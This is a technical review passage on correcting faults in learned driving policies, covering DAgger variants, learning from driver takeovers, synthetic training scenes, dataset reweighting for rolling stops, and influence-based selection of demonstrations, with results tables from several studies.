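DAgger's guarantee covers the conditions in which the policy trains. In *Exploring Data Aggregation in Policy Learning for Vision-based Urban Autonomous Driving* (2020), Prakash, Behl and colleagues trained policies in one CARLA town with dense traffic and measured the percentage of drives completed, both in those conditions and in new weather. Most of the data-aggregation methods generalised poorly, and DAgger's results got worse as it was repeated, even in the training conditions.

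Prakash and colleagues blamed the mixture of data. Each round added mostly uneventful driving, so the rare moments near pedestrians and other cars became a smaller share of the training set. To correct this, they collected about 15 hours of new driving per round but kept only "critical states", the moments when the policy's braking differed most from the expert's. This left about two hours in the first round. They also held the training set at ten hours, dropping some of the original expert data to make room.

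| Method | Training conditions, rounds 1, 2, 3 | New weather, rounds 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 46%, 46%, 36% | 41%, 39%, 38% |
| Critical states only | 47%, 50%, 57% | 25%, 47%, 27% |
| Critical states and fixed-size set | 47%, 60%, 58% | 26%, 47%, 54% |

Driving in a new town was harder. When the weather was also new, the full remedy averaged 27% over five training runs with steering noise added to the expert's recordings, compared with 18% for DAgger and 15% for behaviour cloning. The expert program scored only 43% there.

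Their use of braking to identify useful moments is crude, but it has worked better than one might expect. It gave 50% success in training conditions, against 39% for selecting the moments when the network was most uncertain. Kelly and colleagues had found uncertainty informative, since cars that started where their networks disagreed collided twelve times as often. However, the two teams measured uncertainty differently, and a state can be dangerous without teaching the policy much. A car in shadow mode can easily compare the network's braking with the driver's whenever a person is driving.

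### Learning from takeovers today

Current methods start with a trained policy and use takeovers to train it further on its own mistakes (post-training). *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used the CARLA simulator, with a rule-based program in place of the human expert. The program took control for two seconds when it predicted a collision or when its steering differed sharply from the policy's. The policy first learned to imitate the program's actions, then went through preference training, which raises the probability of the program's action relative to the policy's own choice.

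Imitation alone raised the share of successful routes from 25.4% to 29.8% in one round, and adding preference training raised it to 34.9%, so copying corrections alone had left some of the unwanted behaviour in place. Repeated rounds raised the share to 40.8%, with little gain after the fourth. The policy still tended to sit motionless at junctions, and Liu and colleagues kept a hand-written rule that moved it forward.

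The follow-up system, TakeVLA, addresses the missing seconds before a takeover. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a vision-language-action model, which writes a short statement of what it will do and why before it outputs a path. There was no correct path to copy for the second before each takeover, so the researchers supplied a correct sentence instead. For example, they replaced "Decelerate to stay behind" a vehicle with "Stop now to avoid a collision". The model had already learned to match its path to its words, so better words should lead to earlier braking. A final stage used reinforcement learning in reconstructions of the takeover scenes.

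Gao and colleagues ran three rounds, each with about 50,000 takeover-related samples. On Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark of 220 routes, the driving score rose from 84.8 to 89.7 and the success rate from 64.8% to 73.7%. In tests after the first round, takeover data alone raised the success rate to 68.5%, and the other parts of the method barely changed that figure. Adding the sentences for the second before a takeover lengthened the average time to collision from 7.5 to 8.0 seconds. The training mix with 20% takeover data performed best, and the one with only takeover data performed worst.

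*RoG-DAgger* (2026) addresses takeovers that come too early or too late. It simulates the car's motion a short way ahead to decide when the expert should take over and what the expert should demonstrate. On Fail2Drive, a test outside the training distribution, it succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 55% for SimLingo, the model that TakeVLA also started from. This is better evidence of a general correction than a higher score on familiar scenarios would be, although it also comes from simulation.

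The most relevant evidence for developers with a fleet comes from real takeovers. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, used 11,162 of them, from cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. To construct the action that the driver should have taken earlier, they moved the recorded correction forward in time:

$$\tau_j(k) = p(k\delta + \Delta_j) - p(\Delta_j)$$

In this formula, $p(s)$ is the car's recorded position $s$ seconds from now, $\delta$ is a time step of 0.1 seconds, $k$ counts the steps, and $\Delta_j$ is a shift of 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. Subtracting $p(\Delta_j)$ makes the new path start where the car is now. If the driver starts braking three seconds from now and the shift is two seconds, braking starts after one second in the new path.

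A shifted path can be wrong, as when turning two seconds early on a curved ramp may take the car over the kerb. Ren and colleagues therefore mixed the shifted paths with variations on the policy's own plans and trained a separate network to score them all. They replaced the recorded path only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only when another path scored clearly higher. This changed about a third of the training targets in that window. A looser rule that replaced 78% of them produced a worse policy.

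They tested the policies in digital reconstructions of 587 other takeover scenes. The original policy passed 70.9%, a policy that copied the recordings directly passed 75.3%, and the policy trained on the revised paths passed 81.6%. Direct copying did slightly worse than no retraining when another car cut in (by about five scenes) and when the car had to pass an obstacle with oncoming traffic (by about one), but the overall gain was much larger. However, the surrounding traffic replayed its recorded movements without reacting, and every test scene came from a takeover, so the test could have missed a regression in ordinary driving.

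### What more recording cannot supply

Takeovers become rarer as the policy improves. In the last round of Kelly and colleagues' experiment, the driver supplied fewer labels than planned because the driver seldom had to take over. On the road, if a correction halves the rate of a fault, collecting the next thousand examples of it takes twice as long.

Recording more of the same drivers also fails when those drivers are the source of the fault. In the earlier example of a stop sign with 70 full stops and 30 rolls, the developer would have to add 2,900 full stops and no rolls to reduce the rate of rolling to 1%. Drivers who disagree about when to intervene cause a similar problem. If some of them take over during a safe but slow merge, a policy that copies them may learn to avoid the merge.

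Takeover data also has the mismatch that Nguyen and colleagues studied, between what the demonstrator knows and what the policy can sense. TakeVLA's time to collision hardly improved after the first round. Gao and colleagues suspect this was because the expert program had complete information about the scene, while the model had only one forward-facing camera. A human supervisor creates the same mismatch when they glance over a shoulder or hear a siren.

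Finally, a thousand examples from one place may teach the policy to rely on features of that place. Prakash and colleagues' results were much worse in a second town, and Ren and colleagues worked in three cities, so how their policy would drive in a fourth is unknown. Staged collection carries the greatest risk, because every example may show the same bus in the same car park, and a network could learn to stop for the car park. Moving between sites helps, and so does recording the car driving past the same bus with its red lights off and its stop arm folded.

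## When can synthetic examples do the job of real ones?

Software can produce scenes of a stopped school bus on fifty different streets, so a developer doesn't have to send a bus to each one. But a training example must include both what the car senses and the path it should take. In a recording, the human driver supplies the path. Nobody drove through a synthetic scene, so its path has to come from somewhere else. If that path is wrong, the policy learns to drive wrongly, even if the video is realistic.

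Developers can make synthetic examples in four main ways. They can shift a recorded car out of position, drive in a hand-built simulator, reconstruct a real scene in 3D and change it, or generate video with a world model. A world model is a learned model that predicts or renders how a driving scene will develop.

### Shifting the recorded car

Developers can address covariate shift by creating the off-centre views that recordings lack and pairing each with a path back to the centre. NVIDIA's engineers did this in 2016 with cameras mounted to the left and right of the central one. Images from a side camera look roughly like those the central camera would record if the car had drifted, and the engineers labelled them with steering that would bring the car back.

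Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) applied the idea at Waymo in *ChauffeurNet*. They had found that plain behaviour cloning could not handle complex situations, even with 30 million examples. Their policy received the output of a perception system, so they could shift the car in a recording without redrawing camera images. They also added training penalties for undesirable events and a term that encouraged progress. The shifted examples make the penalties more useful, because a collision penalty has little effect on recordings in which the car never comes close to a collision. The resulting policy handled complex situations in simulation and also drove a real car.

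This method labels each example as if the right response is to return to the recorded path. That is usually true on an empty road, but if a cyclist is riding between the car and that path, steering straight back could be the worst choice. The recorded traffic was also responding to a car in a different position, so it may behave oddly around the shifted one.

### Reconstructing a real scene

A three-dimensional reconstruction of a recorded street can show it from positions the car never occupied. *SimScale* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a very large number of small, soft-edged coloured blobs. A program adjusts the blobs until they reproduce the recorded images, and can then draw them from a new viewpoint. *SimScale* modelled the background and each vehicle separately, so that the vehicles could move.

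The synthetic examples started from about 100,000 recorded scenarios. In each, the simulated car spends four seconds on a path the human driver didn't take, finishing as much as 2 metres to the side of the driver's position and as much as 20 metres ahead or behind. An automatic driver then takes over for four more seconds, and its path becomes the label. The surrounding vehicles react to the car throughout.

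Tian and colleagues compared two automatic drivers. The "recovery" driver searches about 103,000 recorded human paths for one that fits the car's current motion and leads back to where the human driver ended up. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, reads the exact position of every road user from the simulation and may take a different path from the human driver's. The researchers discarded any path that caused a collision, broke a traffic rule or made too little progress.

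The test was navhard, a benchmark of difficult scenarios with a score out of 100 for safety, rule-keeping, progress and comfort.

| Policy | Real data only | With recovery paths | With rule-based planner's paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 24.4 | 29.8 | 30.2 |
| DiffusionDrive | 27.5 | 30.4 | 32.6 |
| GTRS-Dense (larger version) | 41.9 | 46.4 | 47.7 |

The rule-based planner's paths helped most in every case. Tian and colleagues explain that a recovery path always leads back to the same recorded drive, so further examples add little variety but more rendering faults.

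The policies may also have learned to drive less comfortably from the planner. On one of the benchmark's comfort measures, the planner, PDM-Closed, scores only 36.0 in the first stage of the test and 25.4 in the second. DiffusionDrive scored 79.6 and 72.8 before it trained on the planner's paths, and 59.6 and 31.9 afterwards. With the recovery paths, which came from human drivers, its scores fell less, to 76.9 and 46.8. The overall score still rose, so a developer who looked only at the total would have missed the drop in comfort.

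Part of the improvement may also come from the policies' familiarity with rendered images. The first stage of navhard uses real images, but the second uses scenes rendered with the same splatting technique as the training data. With the planner's paths, DiffusionDrive gained 0.8 points in the first stage and 6.3 in the second. LTF gained about as much in both (5.0 and 5.6), so familiarity can't be the whole explanation. On navtest, a broader set of 12,146 real scenarios, the best synthetic training for each policy added 0.8 to 2.9 points.

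Some policies can learn from simulated examples that have no labelled path. GTRS-Dense scores a fixed list of candidate paths, so it can learn from a simulator's score for each candidate instead of from one correct path. The larger version reached 48.0 on navhard this way. But when Tian and colleagues trained it on real data alone, removing the human paths lowered its score from 41.9 to 38.8. The simulator's scores could replace demonstrations only while human demonstrations elsewhere in the training data still guided the policy.

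### Staging failures in a built simulator

In a hand-built simulator such as CARLA, designers model the streets and programs control the traffic. Developers can crash a car there as often as they like, and the simulator provides the exact position of every object. But its images don't look like real ones, which Tian and colleagues identify as a barrier to using the trained policies on real roads.

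*SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected driving mistakes, including crashes, in the CARLA simulator. It ran 13 partly trained versions of a driving agent with random noise added to their controls. It also made an expert policy commit two scripted mistakes, holding the brake when it should have pulled away and holding the throttle when it should have braked. The late-braking mistake started only where the expert could still stop in time. The resulting 22 million time steps include about 30,600 collisions. Whichever agent was driving, the dataset records what the expert would have done at that moment. As in DAgger, an expert provides the labels, but here the mistakes come from agents other than the one being trained.

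Even without staged mistakes, the expert collided 1,669 times in about 278 simulated hours, or roughly once every ten minutes. Other traffic probably caused some of those collisions, but an expert with this record is bound to give some bad labels.

Qu and colleagues used the data to train a world model that predicts the next 1.6 seconds for each of 270 candidate manoeuvres, including the chance of a collision. The car picks its action from the best of these. They tested it on 76 routes, three times each, using CARLA's driving score on a scale from 0 to 1. A policy that only imitated the expert's labels scored 0.65. Planning with the world model and a penalty for collision risk raised this to 0.70, and a further million steps of the system's own driving raised it to 0.77.

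Only 2,896 of the 21,287 collisions they analysed involved a pedestrian, so they then generated 6.5 million more time steps, 2.5 million of them with scripted pedestrians stepping into the road, and retrained the system. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 8.8 to 5.5 per 100 km, and those with vehicles from 20.6 to 16.0. But the car got stuck in 11.0% of drives, up from 6.6%, and the rise in driving score to 0.80 was not statistically significant.

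Qu and colleagues also trained four baseline methods on the same data without the expert's labels, which helps show whether the labels mattered. Three did worse than the full system, scoring from 0.43 to 0.73, but DreamerV3, which learns from rewards inside its own world model, scored 0.82 and did not differ significantly from the full system. Recordings of failures and their consequences may therefore be enough for a method that learns from outcomes. In a second simulator, MetaDrive, DreamerV3 crashed in 44.3% of the dangerous scenarios and the full system in 31.4%, but only the full system had practised there for a million steps.

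In CARLA, these systems received an exact overhead map from the simulator, and in MetaDrive, they received a list of measurements such as the distances to other vehicles and to the road edges. None of them drove from camera images, so the experiments avoid the problem of unrealistic images, and the move to cameras remains untested.

### Generating video with a world model

A world model can draw a scene that nobody recorded or modelled. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CorrectAD*, made one part of an automated repair loop. The team came from Westlake University and the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, and the loop imitates how a car company handles a reported failure:

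1. The planner runs on recorded training scenes. A scene counts as a failure if the planned path would hit a vehicle, a pedestrian or a barrier.
2. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, receives the six camera views with the planner's output drawn on them. It classifies the cause as foreground, background or weather, then describes it in more detail.
3. A language model turns the description into a data requirement, such as dimly lit scenes with unclear road markings.
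4. The system searches the training set for scenes that fit the requirement and takes their captions and layouts. A layout gives the positions of road users and the lines of the road.
5. DriveSora, a video generator with 1.1 billion parameters, draws new six-camera video from each caption and layout.
6. The researchers fine-tune the planner on the old and new data together and start again.

Ma and colleagues ran three rounds on nuScenes, a public dataset with 700 training and 150 validation scenes of 20 seconds each. For the planner UniAD, the average collision rate of planned paths fell from 0.31% to 0.19%, a drop of 39%. Their version of AIDE, an earlier method that retrieves similar recordings instead of generating new ones, reached 0.28%. For a second planner, VAD, the rate fell much less, from 0.22% to 0.20%.

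Adding generated video without the failure analysis left UniAD's collision rate at 0.31%, the same as before any correction. Failure analysis without generated video lowered it to 0.29%. The quality of the video also mattered, since replacing DriveSora with each of two other generators gave rates of 0.27% and 0.23%.

The headline claim is that the method corrects 62.5% of failures on nuScenes, but the published counts for UniAD don't support it.

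| Round | Failures left from the round before | New failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 22 |
| 1 | 18 | 1 | 19 |
| 2 | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 14 |

The total fell by 36%. The 62.5% figure can only come from dividing the ten failures left in the last round by the sixteen before it, which gives the share that the round did not correct. Each round also added more new failures than the previous one, though with counts this small that could be chance.

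The second dataset was Li Auto's own, with 3 million training scenes and 600,000 for validation. Ma and colleagues claim that the method corrected 49.8% of failures there and cut collisions by 27%, but their results for this dataset give no collision rate. The 27% fall was in the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's, which went from 0.85 to 0.62 metres. The method therefore imitated the driver more closely, but a path can move closer to the driver's without becoming safer.

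Ma and colleagues don't say where the correct path for a generated video comes from. The most likely source is the human driver's path in the scene that supplied the layout. That would be a sensible label as long as the video changes only the scene's appearance. But if the caption turns a dry road icy, the driver's original speed may be too high, and the example would teach the planner to ignore the ice.

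The diagnoses raise a similar doubt. In the researchers' worked example, GPT-4o attributes a collision to a slippery road. But the test that found the collision was open-loop, so the car never moved and could not have skidded. Rain may have made the images harder to interpret, which would be a reason to generate rainy scenes. But the labels those scenes need would depend on whether the planner misread the image or misjudged the grip.

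### Putting a stop sign where there was none

Reconstruction also lets developers add objects to a real scene, so they can correct the rolling stop directly. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, took junctions without traffic lights from nuScenes and inserted a stop sign and a stop line where these were missing. They generated the correct path from a written rule, under which the car stops with its bumper half a metre before the line, waits two seconds or until the cross traffic has cleared, and then moves off. They kept the recorded driver's path only where the driver had already made a full stop at a real sign, so no rolling stops could enter the new labels.

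In other scenes the sign faced the cross street and the car had the right of way, so a policy could not do well by stopping at every sign. After each round of training, Luo and colleagues measured how often the policy failed in each kind of situation and generated more examples of those where it failed most.

The experiment started with two public vision-language-action models, AutoVLA and ReCogDrive. After four rounds, AutoVLA planned a proper stop in 89.7% of approaches, up from 10.0%, and ReCogDrive in 66.7%, up from none. A proper stop meant standing almost still for a full second. The test junctions were new to the models, but only two of the junctions had a sign that the car had to obey, and those two provided ten separate approaches. The test was also open-loop.

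The same team's work on another fault shows how misleading an open-loop result can be. They inserted a parked vehicle and a pedestrian who steps out from behind it, and wrote a rule that the car slows to 4 metres per second before reaching the vehicle and brakes if somebody appears. After five rounds, the share of critical moments at which the planned path avoided the pedestrian rose from 26.1% to 57.9% for AutoVLA and from 39.0% to 76.5% for ReCogDrive. The researchers then let the models drive in the reconstructed scenes.

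| Model | Measure | Original | After open-loop training | After closed-loop training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Hit the pedestrian | 35.6% | 74.9% | 12.3% |
| AutoVLA | Passed safely | 59.5% | 22.7% | 78.5% |
| ReCogDrive | Hit the pedestrian | 43.6% | 9.8% | 4.9% |
| ReCogDrive | Passed safely | 15.3% | 42.9% | 85.9% |

Training on synthetic examples improved AutoVLA's plans, but the model then hit the pedestrian twice as often. Covariate shift is a likely reason, because the synthetic examples showed each scene only from the rule-based expert's path. Closed-loop training fixed this, using a form of DAgger in which the rule-based expert supplied the labels.

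Choosing the examples by failure rate seems to have helped. With the same amount of training, ReCogDrive reached 75.1% on the open-loop test when the researchers updated the mix after every round, 72.3% when they kept the mix from the first round, and about 69% with evenly spread or random examples. The 95% interval around the best figure is 71.5% to 78.7%, so its lead over the fixed mix may be due to chance.

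Luo and colleagues also put ReCogDrive in a full-size van on a closed track, with no further training, and pulled a child-sized dummy out from behind a parked vehicle. The original model got past the dummy without the safety driver braking in one of five attempts, the model after open-loop training in four, and the version that had done best in closed-loop simulation in only two. Five attempts per version are too few to rank them reliably, but the trial suggests that a correction learned entirely from altered scenes can carry over to a real vehicle.

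### Artefacts and physical errors

Synthetic scenes add a new source of misleading cues. If rendered pedestrians have a faint halo, and the correct action is always to brake for them, a network can learn to brake for the halo. The usual defence is to include the same artefact in scenes that call for a different action. The stop-sign scenes did this, since some inserted signs did not apply to the car. The pedestrian scenes did it only for the parked vehicle, which also appeared in matching scenes without a pedestrian. No set included an inserted pedestrian who stayed on the pavement, so the test could not show whether the models recognised a person or a rendering fault.

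The models learned little about the pedestrian. After training, AutoVLA planned to slow down before the parked vehicle in 57.5% of cases, up from 10.0%, but it braked harder once the pedestrian appeared in only 11.5%, up from 9.0%. The expert slowed for the parked vehicle in every scene, and the models copied that. Slowing down near parked vehicles is good driving and prevents collisions, but a developer might wrongly conclude from the score that the models had learned to respond to the pedestrian.

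Leaving out the matching scenes improved the score but made the error worse. When Luo and colleagues did this, ReCogDrive's plans avoided the pedestrian at 94.4% of critical moments instead of 75.1%. But ReCogDrive was braking almost everywhere, so its progress with no pedestrian present fell from 67% of the expert's to 22%.

Faulty scenes had a similar but milder effect. The researchers normally rejected a scene if the pedestrian appeared at the wrong time or was too small in the image, or if a standard detector failed to recognise a person. Without these checks, the collision-free rate rose to 80.4%, but the response to the pedestrian weakened and progress dropped. Like CARLA's all-knowing demonstrator, faulty scenes train a network to brake for no visible reason.

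Physical errors are harder to catch because every frame can look right. The inserted pedestrian walks in a straight line at a constant speed and never hesitates or jumps back, so a policy may learn to rely on pedestrians moving that way. Traffic replayed from a recording is also unrealistic, because it doesn't react to the car. In one comparison by Tian and colleagues, GTRS-Dense scored 46.7 with 120,000 examples that had reacting traffic and 45.6 with 141,000 that had replayed traffic.

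### How much real driving to keep

Developers normally mix synthetic examples with real ones, partly to keep the policy from adapting to rendered images. Luo and colleagues varied the mixture in their pedestrian experiment with ReCogDrive:

| Share of real examples | Critical moments without a collision | Change in error on ordinary real driving |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79.6% | +41.3% |
| 50% | 76.7% | +4.3% |
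| 67% | 74.4% | +4.6% |
| 80% | 75.1% | +5.4% |

Training only on synthetic scenes gave the best score on the target fault but made ordinary driving much worse. Using real data for half of the training set prevented most of this harm, and adding more real data made little difference.

The best ratio of synthetic to real examples also depends on the policy. In experiments by Tian and colleagues, LTF began to get worse once there was one synthetic example for each real one, while DiffusionDrive was still improving at more than two to one. The synthetic data contained several good paths from similar positions in the same scene. LTF outputs a single path and tends to average them, whereas DiffusionDrive can represent several alternatives. A developer who sees synthetic data stop helping should therefore check whether the policy can represent more than one good path before concluding that the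 images are at fault.

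## How can changing the existing dataset remove an unwanted behaviour?

A developer can also change what a policy learns without recording or generating any new scenes. In behaviour cloning, each recording contributes a scene $s_i$, a path $\tau_i$ and a weight $w_i$, and a developer can edit all three. Take the earlier stop sign, where 70 drivers stopped fully and 30 rolled through. There are four things to do with those hundred recordings:

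- Remove the 30 rolls, so that only full stops remain.
- Relabel the rolls, keeping the camera images but replacing each driver's path with one that stops at the line.
- Reweight the recordings. If each full stop counts about eight times as much as a roll, full stops make up 95% of the total.
- Rebalance the mix by drawing full stops more often during training, until they make up 95% of the approaches drawn.

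The simplest change is to remove the examples that show the unwanted behaviour, but this also discards their scenes, and one of those might be the dataset's only example of a stop sign in fog. Relabelling keeps the scenes and replaces the human driver's paths. *DriveZero* relabels a whole dataset using a teacher trained by reinforcement learning. The teacher drives on from each recorded frame, and the camera-based policy learns the teacher's path instead of the human's. The teacher can also show several paths from the same frame, where the human driver took only one.

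A car that rolled through a stop line never stood there, so even after relabelling, its recording contains no images from a stationary car and no example of when to pull away. A policy trained only on relabelled rolling stops might stop correctly and then stay there, so the developer still needs some recordings of full stops.

Rebalancing can also change the mix of manoeuvres. In *On the Choice of Data for Efficient Training and Validation*, Klingner, Müller and colleagues left long routes out of their CARLA training data because these are mostly lane-following. Lane-following made up 78% of the driving on their long test routes, compared with about 45% on validation routes with a single junction or turn. But they also found that the flawed program they used as the expert was one of the main limits on the learned policy, and changing the mix of manoeuvres doesn't correct the expert.

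### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla's first rolling stops were deliberate. On 20 October 2020, Tesla sent a small group of FSD Beta testers an update with a "rolling stop" function. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted, the function let the car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) if the driver had enabled it in the settings. The car also had to have a clear enough view and detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and every road at the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Otherwise the car would stop fully.

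Tesla discussed the function with NHTSA twice in January 2022 and decided on a recall the day after the second meeting. The recall covered 53,822 cars, and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries related to the function. The remedy was a software update that disabled the function, and the filing doesn't mention any retraining.

Rolling stops came up again when Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, demonstrated FSD V12 in a livestream in August 2023. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports that Musk said V12 had no line of code for stopping at stop signs. Elluswamy, who was also in the car, said that only 0.5% of people actually stop. Musk added that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. His description fits any of the four operations, as well as synthetic examples. The training had not fully worked.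 At one junction, the car slowed without stopping and drove over the painted stop marker.

The 0.5% figure is ambiguous. Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* reports that Musk first gave the share as barely 5%, and that his companion corrected him, saying that 0.5% of drivers come to a complete stop at all stop signs. If the figure counts only drivers who stop at every sign, the share of individual approaches with a full stop could be much higher. In Quebec between 1979 and 1985, roadside observers counted 12% to 33% of drivers stopping fully when there was no cross traffic, and 59% to 78% when there was. Part of the difference may come from how a stop is defined, since an observer may count a car as stopped when its own sensors still record some movement.

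Tesla also filtered its training data more generally. Greenspun (2023) quotes Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, in which the Tesla engineer Dhaval Shroff says that "we only use data from humans when they handled a situation well". Employees graded video clips, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". It is debatable whether that standard excludes rolling through an empty junction. Isaacson also wrote that US regulators were studying whether self-driving cars should be allowed to copy human habits such as creeping at stop signs, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v12 shifts away from ‘rules-based’ approach*.

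The recall is on record with a regulator. The 0.5% figure and the descriptions of the special training and grading come from people at Tesla. None of these accounts includes the rate of full stops before and after the training.

### What a weight of 3,800 does

Suppose that 0.5% of recorded approaches really do end in a full stop. Let $q$ be that share and $r$ the share that the developer wants in training. Each full stop then needs this much weight relative to a roll:

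$$\frac{w_{\text{stop}}}{w_{\text{roll}}} = \frac{r}{1-r}\cdot\frac{1-q}{q}$$

For $q = 0.005$ and $r = 0.95$, the ratio is $19 \times 199 = 3{,}781$. With the same $r$, the ratio is 361 if the true share $q$ is 5%, and 57 if it is 25%. A developer should therefore measure the share carefully before choosing weights.

With 100,000 recorded approaches, there would be 500 full stops and 99,500 rolls. To keep stop signs from outweighing the rest of the dataset, the developer can hold the total weight at 100,000, which gives each full stop a weight of 190 and each roll about 0.05. A policy that matches this weighted mix and samples its paths in proportion to it will still roll through one time in twenty. Reducing that to one in a hundred requires weighting each full stop 19,701 times as heavily as each roll.

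With these weights, the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, is about 554. This means a weighted average over the 100,000 recordings is about as noisy as a plain average over 554 of them.

Giving those stops more weight also gives more weight to the drivers who made them. If one careful driver contributed 50 of the 500 stops, that driver's share of the total weight rises from 0.05% to 9.5%. The policy may then also copy the driver's other habits, such as waiting two metres short of the line. If many of the careful drivers live in one suburb or own the same model of car, that suburb's junctions and that model's camera height gain weight too.

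Reweighting also changes the mix of traffic conditions, because people stop more often when something is coming. Suppose 200 of 1,000 approaches have cross traffic, and 70% of drivers stop fully in those and 20% in the rest, rates within the range of the Quebec counts. That gives 300 full stops and 700 rolls, so weighting each full stop about 44 times as heavily as each roll brings the overall share of full stops to 95%. But the share is 99% with cross traffic and only 92% without it, so the policy is still most likely to roll at empty junctions, as people are. Approaches with cross traffic also grow from 20% of the training weight to 45%, which could make the policy expect traffic that isn't there. Setting the weights separately for junctions with and without cross traffic solves both problems, but the developer has to know that cross traffic affects whether people stop.

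Whether to reweight or rebalance depends on how the network is trained. Networks usually learn from small batches of examples. A random batch of 64 approaches has a 73% chance of containing no full stop. With reweighting, when a full stop does appear, its weight of 190 causes a sudden, large change in the parameters. Rebalancing avoids these changes by drawing full stops more often, but each of the 500 then appears about 190 times in every 100,000 draws, and the network may memorise them.

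Even the right mix of recordings can leave a misleading cue in place, such as the car's own motion, which *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) lists among the known shortcuts of learned planners. Drivers who stop fully probably brake earlier, so the car's speed 20 metres before the stop line may already predict whether the driver will stop fully. A network that relies on this speed will stop if the car happens to be braking early and roll through if it isn't. Changing only that speed in simulation would show whether the network relies on it.

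### Finding the examples behind a fault

A speed log is enough to find rolling stops. The source of other faults, such as hesitating at a green light, may be much harder to spot. The direct method is to leave out one recording, retrain and see whether the fault changes, but nobody can do that a million times. An influence function estimates the result without retraining. *TUCO* (2026), which uses the method to select demonstrations for robots, gives the formula, based on work by Koh and Liang in 2017:

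$$\Psi(\hat{z}, z) = -\nabla_\theta f(\hat{z};\theta_0)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta_0)$$

Here $z$ is a training example, $\ell$ is its loss (the penalty for predicting it badly), and $\theta_0$ is the set of trained parameters. The gradient on the right describes how the loss on $z$ changes with each parameter. $H$ is the curvature of the total training loss, which measures how strongly the rest of the data holds the parameters in place. The function $f$ is the behaviour the developer cares about in a test scene $\hat{z}$, such as the speed at which the planned path crosses the stop line. The product of these terms is the rate at which $f$ changes as $z$ is given more weight in training.

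The stop sign with 70 stops and 30 rolls illustrates this with a single parameter, the probability $p$ of stopping. The average loss is $-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = 0.7$, where its curvature is $1/0.21$. The loss on one roll is $-\ln(1-p)$, and its gradient at $p = 0.7$ is $1/0.3$. If $f$ is $p$ itself, the influence of a roll is $-0.21/0.3 = -0.7$. Each recording is a hundredth of the data, so removing one roll should raise $p$ by 0.007, to 0.707. Retraining on the remaining 99 gives $70/99$, which also rounds to 0.707.

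The estimate is poor for large groups. According to the formula, removing all 30 rolls should raise $p$ to 0.91, but the true value is 1. The formula also assumes a smooth loss and an invertible $H$. For a network with millions of parameters, $H$ is far too large to compute, so practical methods approximate it.

The choice of $f$ matters too, because good imitation does not guarantee good driving. *CUPID* (2025) estimates how each demonstration affects a robot's expected reward from its own attempts. For a driving policy, the equivalent would be to estimate how each demonstration affects closed-loop driving.

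### PAD: valuing a demonstration by its effect on the policy

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PAD*, applied influence estimates to driving. Their candidates were 208,413 synthetic demonstrations from the collection that Tian and colleagues built. The method has five steps:

1. Train a planner on real data and score its driving from 0 to 100 on 4,000 real scenes kept out of that training.
2. Convert each score $s_j$ into $A_j = (s_j - \mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ is the average score and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. $A_j$ is positive where the planner did better than its own average.
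3. For every scene and every candidate, compute the gradient of the planner's imitation loss, using only the parameters that produce the path, and compress it to 2,048 numbers.
4. Estimate $g_{ij}$, the amount by which extra weight on candidate $i$ would reduce the loss on scene $j$, and add up $\psi_i = \sum_j A_j\, g_{ij}$.
5. Add the candidates with the highest values of $\psi$ to the real data and retrain the whole planner.

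In step 4, a candidate loses value if it improves imitation in a scene where the planner drove badly, because $A_j$ is negative there. Xu and colleagues want candidates that push the planner in the direction associated with its better driving. To correct a specific fault, a developer would probably have to replace $A_j$ with weights that favour correct paths in scenes showing that fault. The experiments did not test this.

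For the planner DiffusionDrive, they compared the best quarter of the candidates with several alternatives:

| Training data | navtest | navhard |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 84.8 | 27.9 |
| Real and all synthetic | 85.5 | 31.3 |
| Real and a random quarter | 85.7 | 29.2 |
| Real and the rule-based planner's paths | 85.9 | 31.7 |
| Real and PAD's best quarter | 88.3 | 32.9 |

The 3.5-point gain over real data on navtest may overstate the improvement. The progress part of the score is about 87 in some published results and about 96 in others, with no clear relation to the training data, so the results may use different versions of that measure. Comparing PAD's quarter with the random quarter is safer because their progress scores are almost the same, and there PAD leads by 2.6 points. Most of that lead comes from smoother driving and staying within the drivable area. The collision measure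 rose only from 98.1 to 98.3.

On navhard, PAD's advantage is smaller than it appears in the table. Tian and colleagues had reported 32.6 for the same planner with the rule-based planner's paths, and a competing method, AutoScale, has a published score of 33.5.

The best evidence for the values themselves is a removal test. Xu and colleagues sorted the candidates into five equal groups by $\psi$, then retrained the planner with one group left out at a time. The planner scored 84.31 with all five groups. Leaving out the two lowest-valued groups raised the score by 0.70 and 1.41, while leaving out the others lowered it by 0.05, 0.40 and 1.30, with the largest drop for the highest-valued group. This order is almost exactly as predicted, but five groups with one training run each provide limited evidence.

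Xu and colleagues repeated the valuation for two other planners, LTF and MeanFuser, and found that the rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between planners of 0.03 to 0.11. The top quarters of any two planners' rankings shared about 15% of their combined members, close to the 14% expected by chance. They conclude that a demonstration has no value apart from the policy that learns from it. Noise in the estimates would also produce low agreement, so it would help to know how well two valuations for the same planner agree. Either way, a developer who changes the planner's architecture should not reuse the old selection.

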